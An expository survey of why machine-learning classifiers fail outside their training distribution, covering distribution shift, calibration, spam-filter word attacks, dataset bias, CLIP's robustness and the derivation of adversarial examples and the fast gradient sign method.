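# Why machine-learning systems fail outside the format they were trained on

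## What a training format is and what it means to fail outside it

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Engineers collect inputs, such as photographs or emails, usually pair each one with the output they want, and run an algorithm that adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the examples. After this training, they apply the function to new inputs. These models sort images, filter mail and transcribe speech, and language models answer questions in prose. They can have very low error rates on inputs that resemble the examples but fail badly on other kinds of input, and often nothing in the output shows that they have failed.

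The input format is everything the training inputs have in common, such as resolution, viewpoint, language, question style and page layout, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The inputs usually have more in common than the people who collected them intended.

Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses. The photographers were asked for "photographs of animals". They stood a few metres away in daylight and centred the animal in the frame, as most photographers do. The resulting format is much narrower than the brief, because each picture shows one whole animal, centred, upright and well lit. Nobody required those properties, and the training procedure does not distinguish them from the properties that make a cat a cat. A picture of a dog half out of the frame at dusk fits the brief but falls outside the format.

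A language model tuned on exam questions in English has a format too, though it is harder to see. Every question contains the facts needed to answer it and comes from an examiner who knows the answer. The model may do very well on next year's exam, but a user who writes in Portuguese, forgets to mention a relevant fact, or asks something that has no answer has left the format. The exam questions included no case in which the right reply was that no answer exists.

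### Average error and worst-case error

The training distribution assigns a fixed probability to each possible input, and the training examples are drawn from it. Most machine-learning theory assumes that the inputs met in use come from the same distribution. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms also assume that this distribution does not change in response to the model.

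Write P(x) for the probability of an input x. The average error of a model f is then

R(f) = Σ P(x) · err(f, x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs, and err(f, x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Nobody can compute this sum directly, so engineers estimate it on a hold-out set, a batch of examples that they kept back from training. The hold-out examples almost always come at random from the same collection as the training examples, as Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, noted. When they do, the estimate is good. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, 10,000 independent test examples put the measured error within 1.4 percentage points of R(f) with a probability of at least 95%, however complicated the model is.

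The guarantee covers only R(f), which weights each mistake by P(x). An input that the source never produces has weight zero, so the model's output on it doesn't affect R(f). Rare inputs have almost as little effect. If one photograph in a thousand shows an animal lying on its back, and the classifier misclassifies all such photographs, its measured accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point.

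Worst-case error is the largest error a model makes on any input in a stated set, such as all versions of one photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount. A single failure in the set makes it 100%, even if the average error over the same inputs is 1%. Random testing will usually miss this gap because a random sample seldom includes a rare failure, but someone who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

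Even within the training format, a high average accuracy can still be too low for critical uses. Lohn compared the error rates of 2020 image classifiers with the failure rates that industries tolerate in critical equipment. The best systems on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test, still failed more than once in a hundred uses when they had five guesses per picture. A system that processed ten images a second would have needed an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet the least strict numerical level in aviation, which is one failure in a thousand hours.

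### Confidence

A typical classifier computes one score for each class and converts the scores into shares with the softmax formula. For scores z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, the share of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + …)

Suppose the animal classifier gives a picture the scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives about 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse. The model's answer is "cat", and its confidence, the share assigned to that answer, is 0.67.

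The shares must add up to one, so given a photograph of a fish, the classifier still divides all its probability among cat, dog and horse. It has no option for "none of these". Low scores don't help, because only the differences between scores affect the result, so −98, −99 and −100 give exactly the same shares as 2, 1 and 0. A picture that matches all three animals very badly, but cats slightly less badly, can therefore be classified as a cat with a probability of 0.67. Doubling the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises that probability to 0.87, so an input that exaggerates some cat-like pattern beyond anything in the training set can get a more confident answer than a real cat.

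On the training distribution, a confidence of 0.67 can mean that about two thirds of the answers given at that level are right, which can be checked. Elsewhere, there is no guarantee that the confidence matches how often the answers are right. Engineers can add a class for "something else", but they must then train it on examples, and those examples have their own format.

### Three departures from the format

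An ordinary shift happens when the world changes or someone moves the model to a new place, without anyone trying to fool it. Google's flu model is a well-known case. According to CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, Google researchers noticed in 2008 that searches about flu tracked the spread of the illness, and they built a model that was accurate at first. By 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and Google dropped it in 2015. Google released few details, but the most likely explanation is that people's search habits had changed, partly because Google had changed its own product.

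Under ordinary shift, accuracy can decline gradually rather than collapse. Lohn degraded a thousand ImageNet images in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, each at ten strengths, and tested five standard neural networks on them without retraining. Accuracy fell gradually under most of the changes. Under one kind of blur, it fell roughly linearly, then levelled off far above chance. Lohn drew a similar lesson from published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. On clear read speech, it got 5.2% of words wrong, compared with 5.8% for human transcribers. On real noisy recordings, it got 21.6% wrong, compared with 11.8% for humans. Lohn concluded that the word "brittle" overstates the problem.

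His evidence supports that claim for the average over many inputs. It doesn't show whether individual inputs also fail gradually, because average accuracy will decline gradually even if each picture flips abruptly from right to wrong at a different point along the scale. Lohn also cautions that the speech figures may reflect a recogniser whose training data already included similar accents and noise.

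An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong, while a person would still give the original answer. Lohn treats these as a special case of inputs from outside the training distribution, with the practical difference that an attacker adapts when a model improves, while natural disturbances such as snow do not. Worst-case error therefore matters here, and average error over random disturbances is a poor guide.

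Some inputs, like the fish, belong to no class. CSET uses almost the same example, a cat-and-dog classifier that is given a fish, and compares it with a milder case, in which a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs will probably cope with colour ones. Higher accuracy on cats and dogs doesn't help the classifier label the fish, because the correct answer is missing from its possible outputs. The exam-tuned language model has the same difficulty with a question that rests on a false premise, although it could at least produce the words to say that the premise is false.

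### From a misreading to harm

A misreading occurs when a model treats an input as something other than what it is, or other than what its author meant. A misreading does not always lead to a wrong output. A classifier that classifies a dog as a wolf still gives the right answer if the question was whether the picture shows an animal. A wrong output does harm only when a person or machine acts on it.

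On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index lost 136 billion dollars in value, then recovered three minutes later. According to CSET, the full story of the drop is still unknown, but one likely culprit was trading algorithms that misjudged the message as reliable and wrongly prompted trades.

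The harm a mistake does depends far more on the setting than on the mistake itself. In their spam experiments, Dalvi and colleagues penalized the filter one point for letting a spam message through and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate one. Lohn describes how car makers grade a possible fault by how bad the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver could keep control. An airbag that goes off by itself gets the strictest grade, and the loss of both rear lights gets the mildest. Because the grade depends partly on the driver, automation can raise it even when the component stays the same. Similarly, the same model mistake can do more harm in an agent, a system in which the model's output triggers actions directly.

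A catastrophic failure, then, is one whose harm is severe and cannot be undone, regardless of how badly the model misread its input or how confident it was. CSET contrasts a system for detecting poachers with a military system. Poachers who evade detection today may still be caught next month, but a momentary failure in a military system may leave no chance to correct it.

### Before 2011: expert systems and spam filters

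People complained that capable programs break outside their intended range before the models they now say this about existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, the leading commercial hope for artificial intelligence was the expert system, a program that applied rules handwritten from specialists' knowledge. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called such programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not detect their own limitations. A year later, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, used the same word to describe how large software fails on problems its builders did not foresee.

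McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. Within that range it scored as well as experts in bacterial disease and better than practising physicians. Its input format was explicit, since users could type only single words or standard phrases. If they named a bacterium that was not on its list, it replied "unrecognized response". A softmax classifier has no equivalent of that reply. But MYCIN could also fail without warning. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. McCarthy expected the physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment, and so to catch the error before it harmed the patient.

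*Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) repeats two more cases that Lenat and his colleague Guha had published. A loan program approved an applicant who claimed to be 18 years old and to have spent twenty years in the same job. A program for skin diseases, given a rusty 1969 Chevrolet as its patient, asked about the colour and position of the spots and diagnosed measles. These are anecdotes from people promoting Cyc, a project that Lenat began in 1984 to write down at least a million common-sense facts by hand. They still show programs giving definite answers to inputs that belonged to none of their classes, decades before anyone tested a neural network with a fish.

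Spam filters brought the problem to models fitted to data. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, learns from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. It then adds up one weight per word:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter blocks a message when the total weight of its words exceeds a threshold. Words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative weights, so a spammer can bring the total below the threshold by adding enough of them, without changing the advertisement. A person who opens the message sees the same advertisement with some stray words attached.

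Dalvi and colleagues measured the effect in 2004 on a collection with 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of them in their original form. After a simulated spammer added up to twenty words to each message, it missed all 481. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter, which real spammers do not. The team also trained the filter on one collection of mail and ran it on another from a different source. The results were only marginally worse than with a filter trained on the second collection. A filter could tolerate an ordinary change in its mail and still fail completely when a spammer deliberately added a few words.

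Spammers without inside knowledge could manage something similar, though less reliably. In the same year Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, took one short spam message and made 1,000 variants of it, each with 200 common English words added at random. A filter called SpamBayes accepted all 1,000 as legitimate, both before and after the researchers added the original message to its training data. Another filter, CRM114, caught every one. Wittel and Wu acknowledged that a test with one message and two filters cannot show how widespread the weakness was. But their explanation of the SpamBayes result applies more generally. The filter was working as designed when it accepted messages with many good words and few bad ones.

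In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and the more accurate one appeared more exposed to attack. When both blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a maximum-entropy filter, which fits its weights directly to separating spam from legitimate mail, missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. It also relied far more heavily on a few words. On a scale where added words with a total weight of −1 would get half of the blocked spam through, its most negative single weight was −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. But an attacker had to find those words first, and naive Bayes was on the whole the easier target for attackers who guessed from public word lists. Guessing took about 150 words or fewer against either filter. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed only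 30 words against either. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining on recent mail reduced the damage.

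## From 2011: changes of scene, pose and camera that no attacker made

In Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiments, a filter trained on one collection of mail worked almost as well on mail from another source. The performance of image classifiers has often dropped much more with a change of source, even when nobody was trying to fool them.

### New photographs of the same things

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, compared six collections of photographs that vision researchers used at the time. All six were supposed to represent the same visual world. For each collection, they trained a classifier to pick out pictures of cars, using 500 pictures with a car and 2,000 without, and tested it on all six. The classifiers were support vector machines, a standard method before neural networks became dominant. They were scored by average precision, which reaches 100% when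 a classifier ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. The mean score was 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same collection, and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

The drop varied a great deal. The classifier trained on Caltech-101, which shows cars mostly from the side, scored 96.9% on its own collection and averaged 26.7% on the others. The one trained on PASCAL VOC, which has cars from less usual angles, fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%. A classifier trained to find people in ImageNet rose from 20.7% on ImageNet to 33.9% on the other collections, mainly because two of them were very easy. A difference between scores on two test sets therefore reflects the difficulty of the sets as well as the change of source.

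Torralba and Efros also trained a classifier to name which of twelve collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Given only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, a classifier named the right one 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. The researchers suggested that the collections differ because collectors prefer certain scenes, photographers frame objects in similar ways, and labellers disagree about the boundaries between categories. The pictures without a car are also a tiny sample of everything that is not a car. When the researchers tested detectors against such pictures from all six collections, performance fell by about 20% for three of the collections.

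Later collections were much larger and more varied, but *A Decade’s Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) notes that neural networks had also become far better at finding patterns in data, including bias.

The 2011 collections came from teams with different aims. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to remove that difference by recreating the ImageNet test set. They took pictures from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. All the models they tested did worse on the 10,000 new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of the best model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

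Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old error and the new one into three parts. Let L(S) and L(S′) be a model's error on the old and new test pictures, and L(D) and L(D′) its error over the full distributions behind them. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The last bracket is the luck of the draw, which is too small with 10,000 pictures to explain the drop. The first bracket covers overfitting to the test set. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test pictures for years, so the published scores might have reflected those particular pictures. If that were the main cause, newer models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. They gained slightly more, as the accuracies lay close to the line

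new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures. So accuracy probably dropped because the new pictures were slightly harder, despite the effort to match the old ones. This result also means that the published accuracies depended heavily on small details of how people had selected the photographs.

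### Damaged pictures and unfamiliar poses

Nobody can say exactly how two sets of photographs differ, so other researchers made the changes themselves. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged ImageNet's test pictures in 15 ways, each at five severities. These included noise, motion blur, snow, fog, pixelation and compression. They called the result ImageNet-C and asked researchers not to train on these types of damage.

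Some kinds of damage hide an object more than others, so the benchmark divides each network's errors by AlexNet's. For corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

where E(s,c) is the network's error rate at severity s and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. The mean over the 15 corruptions, multiplied by 100, is the network's overall score. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

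ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, which means it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on damaged pictures. On clean pictures it made 55% as many, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated how much each network's error rose above its clean rate when the pictures were damaged. That rise barely shrank from AlexNet to the ResNets, and may have grown slightly.

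A simple remedy is to add damaged pictures to the training set. Hendrycks and Dietterich advised against it, partly because earlier researchers had found that a network trained on one type of blur did not generalize to other types.

Pose is harder to vary in photographs, so Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used computer graphics. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a taxi and a traffic light, and rendered each against a plain background. They first checked that Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, could recognise the renderings. It was right 83.2% of the time across 36 ordinary views of each object, slightly better than on ImageNet photographs. They then turned and moved the objects at random. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of poses. Turning an object about 8 to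 10 degrees from a correctly classified pose could be enough to cause an error.

The 3% is a share of possible poses. Many of these show the object upside down, or small and far from the camera. Such views would rarely occur on the road, so most of these inputs have a very small P(x) in the notation of average error. But the team found real photographs of vehicles in unusual poses online, and the classifier got those wrong too.

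Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, two other ImageNet networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, also misclassified 99.9% and 99.4%. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, failed on 75.5%. Figures near 99% are to be expected if the other ImageNet networks also fail on most random poses, but they still suggest that the weakness comes from something the networks share, such as their training photographs, and not from a fault in one network. Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses to the training data, but the resulting network did not perform well on new objects of the same classes.

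### Texture, shortcuts and underspecification

A classifier that no longer recognises a bus once it is turned may be relying on something other than the bus's shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used software to give the object in one photograph, such as a cat, the texture of something else, such as elephant skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant".

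Texture is usually enough to do well on ImageNet. The team tested a modified network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. The right answer was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network's design forced it to rely on texture by repainting the whole ImageNet training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time, so the same design could rely on shape when the data required it. It also handled almost every distortion they tried better than the usual network did, with blur the exception. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the usual network. Training on both kinds of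 picture and then again on ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%.

Texture is an example of a shortcut, a cue that works in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many seemingly separate failures of neural networks come from shortcut learning, and pointed to similar behaviour in animals and students. Backgrounds are another common shortcut. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) recounts earlier findings that a network could label the same object differently when its surroundings changed. Some useful cues are even more fragile, and researchers call them non-robust features because a tiny change to the pixels can reverse them.

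A model can come to use a shortcut in two ways. In the first, the model needs the shortcut to get the best possible training score, so high accuracy in training conflicts with good behaviour in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so the ink carried extra information, and any model had to use it to score as well as possible on those photographs.

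In the other case there is no such conflict. Suppose that every training picture of a cow has grass in it and no other picture does. Let s be 1 if the picture contains the shape of a cow and 0 if it doesn't, and let g be 1 or 0 for grass in the same way. A simple classifier computes

score = a·s + b·g

and answers "cow" when the score is above one half. In the training pictures s always equals g, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The classifier might use only shape (a = 1, b = 0), only grass (a = 0, b = 1), or some of each. For a cow on a beach, s is 1 and g is 0, so the score is a, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Hold-out pictures from the same source can't reveal the difference because s equals g in them too.

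D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. Which model it produces then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting values. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On the most heavily pixelated pictures of ImageNet-C, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test set was almost useless for predicting its score on the damaged pictures.

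This is consistent with the close link between old and new accuracy in the re-made ImageNet test, which held across models whose original accuracies ran from 21% to 83%. The 50 copies were practically tied on the ordinary test, so their scores on it could not be used to rank them.

The researchers found the same problem in a medical system. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies with nearly identical confidence patterns on the familiar cameras had clearly different ones on the new camera. A hospital choosing between those two by their standard test results would not have seen this difference.

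D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 versions of a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. More data raised the average score, but scores still varied between versions. The versions averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test and 55.5% on the pixelated pictures. On pictures with altered contrast, the standard deviation across versions was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

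These experiments show that the training data did not fully determine the model, but the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. On the pixelated pictures, the 50 copies lost an average of 56 points, far more than they differed from one another. Changing the seed produces only some of the models that would fit the data equally well, so a much better one might exist, but nothing in ordinary training would favour it.

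### Confidence under shift

A drop in accuracy would be easier to manage if confidence dropped with it, because a user could then ignore the doubtful answers. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |accuracy − average confidence|

where the sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. ECE stands for expected calibration error. If 600 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.9 but only 80% of them are right, and the other 400 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

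A common repair is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the class scores by one number before applying the softmax formula, choosing the number that gives the best match on hold-out data. Dividing the scores 4, 2 and 0 by two gives 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 0.87 to 0.67 without changing the answer. The number then stays fixed, so it corrects the overconfidence the model had on the hold-out data.

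Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether this and other repairs still work after a shift. For images, they used the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C, at five strengths. They also tested text from newsgroups and records of clicks on advertisements. Calibration got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary and slightly damaged test images, but its calibration error rose sharply on heavily damaged ones. On the shifted advertising data, it did worse than no repair on one measure of the quality of the probabilities.

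Ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starts, did best on most of the tests. The team used ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. One large network with twice as many filters did not help in the same way. Underspecification is a plausible explanation. Networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on familiar pictures and disagree on unfamiliar ones, and averaging answers that disagree lowers the confidence. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of pictures of the same classes in ObjectNet, a collection built to vary the settings and positions of objects.

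Even so, the ensembles also became less well calibrated under shift. When Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures from a completely different collection, most methods still produced high confidence. In the pose experiment, a confidence threshold would have removed many errors, because the typical median confidence was 0.41 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones. But the 30 objects still received 797 different wrong labels at a confidence of 0.7 or more.

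### CLIP and the dispute over coverage

In 2021 a model called CLIP appeared to break the pattern. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, and training moves each picture's list closer to the list for its own text and further from the lists for other texts. To classify a picture, a user supplies the names of the possible classes, and CLIP picks the name whose list is closest to the picture's. It can therefore classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot use.

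When earlier models' accuracies on shifted test sets were plotted against their ImageNet accuracies, the points lay close to a straight line. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on a shifted test set lies above this line. Zero-shot CLIP was well above the line and cut the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) shows the same advantage on average over five natural shifts, including the re-made ImageNet test, sketches and ObjectNet.

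Broad training may have taught CLIP better features, so that it could recognise a dog in a photograph, a drawing or a sculpture. Another explanation is that its training data, a huge sample of the internet, already contained drawings, sculptures and odd viewpoints, so the tests were a shift for a model trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP. The two explanations lead to different predictions for inputs that are missing from the internet sample.

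One experiment by Radford and colleagues counts against relying on features alone. They kept CLIP's features and used ImageNet's labelled examples to fit a new final step that turned the features into answers. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly, and almost all the extra robustness disappeared. The features were the same, so the loss must have come from the new final step, which may have picked up cues specific to ImageNet.

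They also checked whether CLIP had trained on copies of the test pictures. Across 35 test sets, the median share of pictures with a near-duplicate in the training data was 2.2%, and the duplicates rarely changed a model's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Memorised test pictures are therefore an unlikely explanation, but coverage remains possible, because a training set can contain thousands of sketches of dogs without containing any sketch from the test.

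The clearest evidence that CLIP depended on what its training data covered came from MNIST, an old and very easy collection of handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP got 88% of them right, fewer than a basic statistical model that works directly on the pixels. When Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no pictures that resembled these digits. They concluded that CLIP did little to solve the problem of brittle generalisation. It relied on the assumption that training on enough data would make everything familiar, which they called "naive".

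Other researchers tried to find out which part of CLIP's training made it robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues (2022) trained some models on ImageNet pictures with captions, as CLIP was trained, and others as ordinary classifiers on the same pictures. On most of the natural shifts, both kinds followed the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as the original CLIP. Captions alone therefore did not produce the robustness, and Fang and colleagues attributed it to CLIP's much more varied training pictures. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) later argued that captions do help.

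Varied training data could help either by improving the features a model learns or by including pictures like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed every training picture that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own pictures are, and trained new models on the rest. If CLIP depended on close matches, the new models should have lost its advantage over ImageNet models. But the new models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models with similar accuracy on ImageNet.

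That is strong evidence against the simplest version of the coverage reading, in which CLIP succeeds because it trained on nearly identical pictures. It doesn't rule out a broader version, because removing the closest matches to a set of sketches still leaves other drawings in the training data, and a model could learn from those how drawings work in general. Better features and broad coverage may then be partly the same explanation, since training on many drawings could give the model better features for drawings.

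The remaining test is to use changes that even the internet does not contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer provides such changes. They searched LAION, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web, and easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. They therefore designed six highly artificial distortions and applied them at five strengths to ImageNet pictures in 16 broad categories. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the new pictures were about 70 from LAION, while those of ImageNet-C were about 40. This supports the claim that the new distortions are rarer on the web, but it does not prove that a model was never trained on anything similar.

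Li and colleagues tested a large network trained on two billion web pictures with CLIP's method and then on ImageNet. It correctly classified 99.8% of undistorted pictures in the 16-category task. They then trained it further on pictures with the same six distortions and tested it again.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Small tiles replaced by other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
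| Picture rebuilt from bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Shifted strips and colours, as in a faulty video | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Patches of other pictures stuck on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The second column shows that web-scale training did not make the network robust to new kinds of damage. The third shows that the pictures still contained much of the information needed for the right answer. Li and colleagues point out that the retrained network probably used cues that people would not, so they don't recommend this retraining as a way to make models robust.

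The distortions are hard for people too. Nineteen volunteers classified the pictures in a laboratory, with two and a half seconds for each. The best of 58 vision models roughly matched the best person on the tiles, the vertical lines and the shifted strips, although people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did far better than people. Li and colleagues see this as a reversal from a few years earlier, when people easily beat models on distorted pictures, and as a sign of real progress on unexpected inputs. But the comparison uses the best model for each distortion, and many of the models did much worse.

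The best models also made different mistakes from people. On a scale where 1 means two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 means they agree no more than by chance, models and people scored between 0 and 0.4. Li and colleagues think the models combine many cues, very probably including the background. A background can help a model name an object hidden under stickers but mislead it when the object appears somewhere unusual.

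## From 2013: small pixel changes that reverse a confident answer

People can easily see stickers on a photograph or a bus on its side, but in 2013 researchers found that networks also fail on pictures that look unchanged. A tiny change spread over all the pixels could make a network give a wrong answer, and the researchers could choose that answer in advance.

### The first adversarial images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l. In symbols, the task is to

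minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

where f is the classifier, ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change, and every pixel of x + r must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Solving this exactly is too hard for a large network, so they minimised an easier expression:

c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss falls as the network assigns more probability to l, and c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the picture. An optimisation algorithm adjusted all the pixels together over many steps, and the researchers varied c to find a small change that still produced the answer l. The search used full knowledge of the network's internal numbers, just as the simulated spammer of 2004 had used full knowledge of the spam filter's weights.

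In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", small pixel changes made every network studied misclassify every picture tried. AlexNet classified every picture in a randomly chosen set as "ostrich" after the change. Across 64 such pictures, the average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes found by the search reduced accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random testing would therefore miss these errors, even though a very small change to any picture can cause one.

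A linear classifier, which just adds up weighted pixels, also failed. It got every digit wrong after an average change of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers.

### The fast gradient sign method

The linear classifier is also the easiest case for seeing how such a small change can have such a large effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with this case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and derived a much faster attack.

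A linear classifier multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = w·x

If an attacker adds a change η to the picture, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the score shifts by w·η. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Each input contributes wᵢηᵢ to the shift, and the attacker can choose each ηᵢ separately. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε:

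η = ε·sign(w)

To push the score down, the attacker reverses all the signs. In both cases every contribution has the same sign, so the total shift has the size

ε·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The budget ε limits the change to any one input, but the shift in the score also grows with the number of inputs.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.005 and each input can change by at most ε = 0.007, one input can shift the score by only 0.000035, but all of them together can shift it by 150,528 × 0.000035, or about 5.3.

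Suppose the classifier decides between "dog" and "not dog", and its score for a certain picture is 2. With two classes, the softmax formula reduces to

confidence in "dog" = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

which gives 88%. The attack lowers the score from 2 to about −3.3, and the confidence in "dog" drops to about 4%. The classifier now gives 96% to the wrong answer.

If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel out. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of n, which is about 388 here. The shift is therefore about 388 × 0.000035 = 0.014, which moves the confidence by roughly a seventh of a percentage point. To get a typical shift of 5.3 from random signs, the attacker would have to change each input by about 2.7, which is more than the range from black to white.

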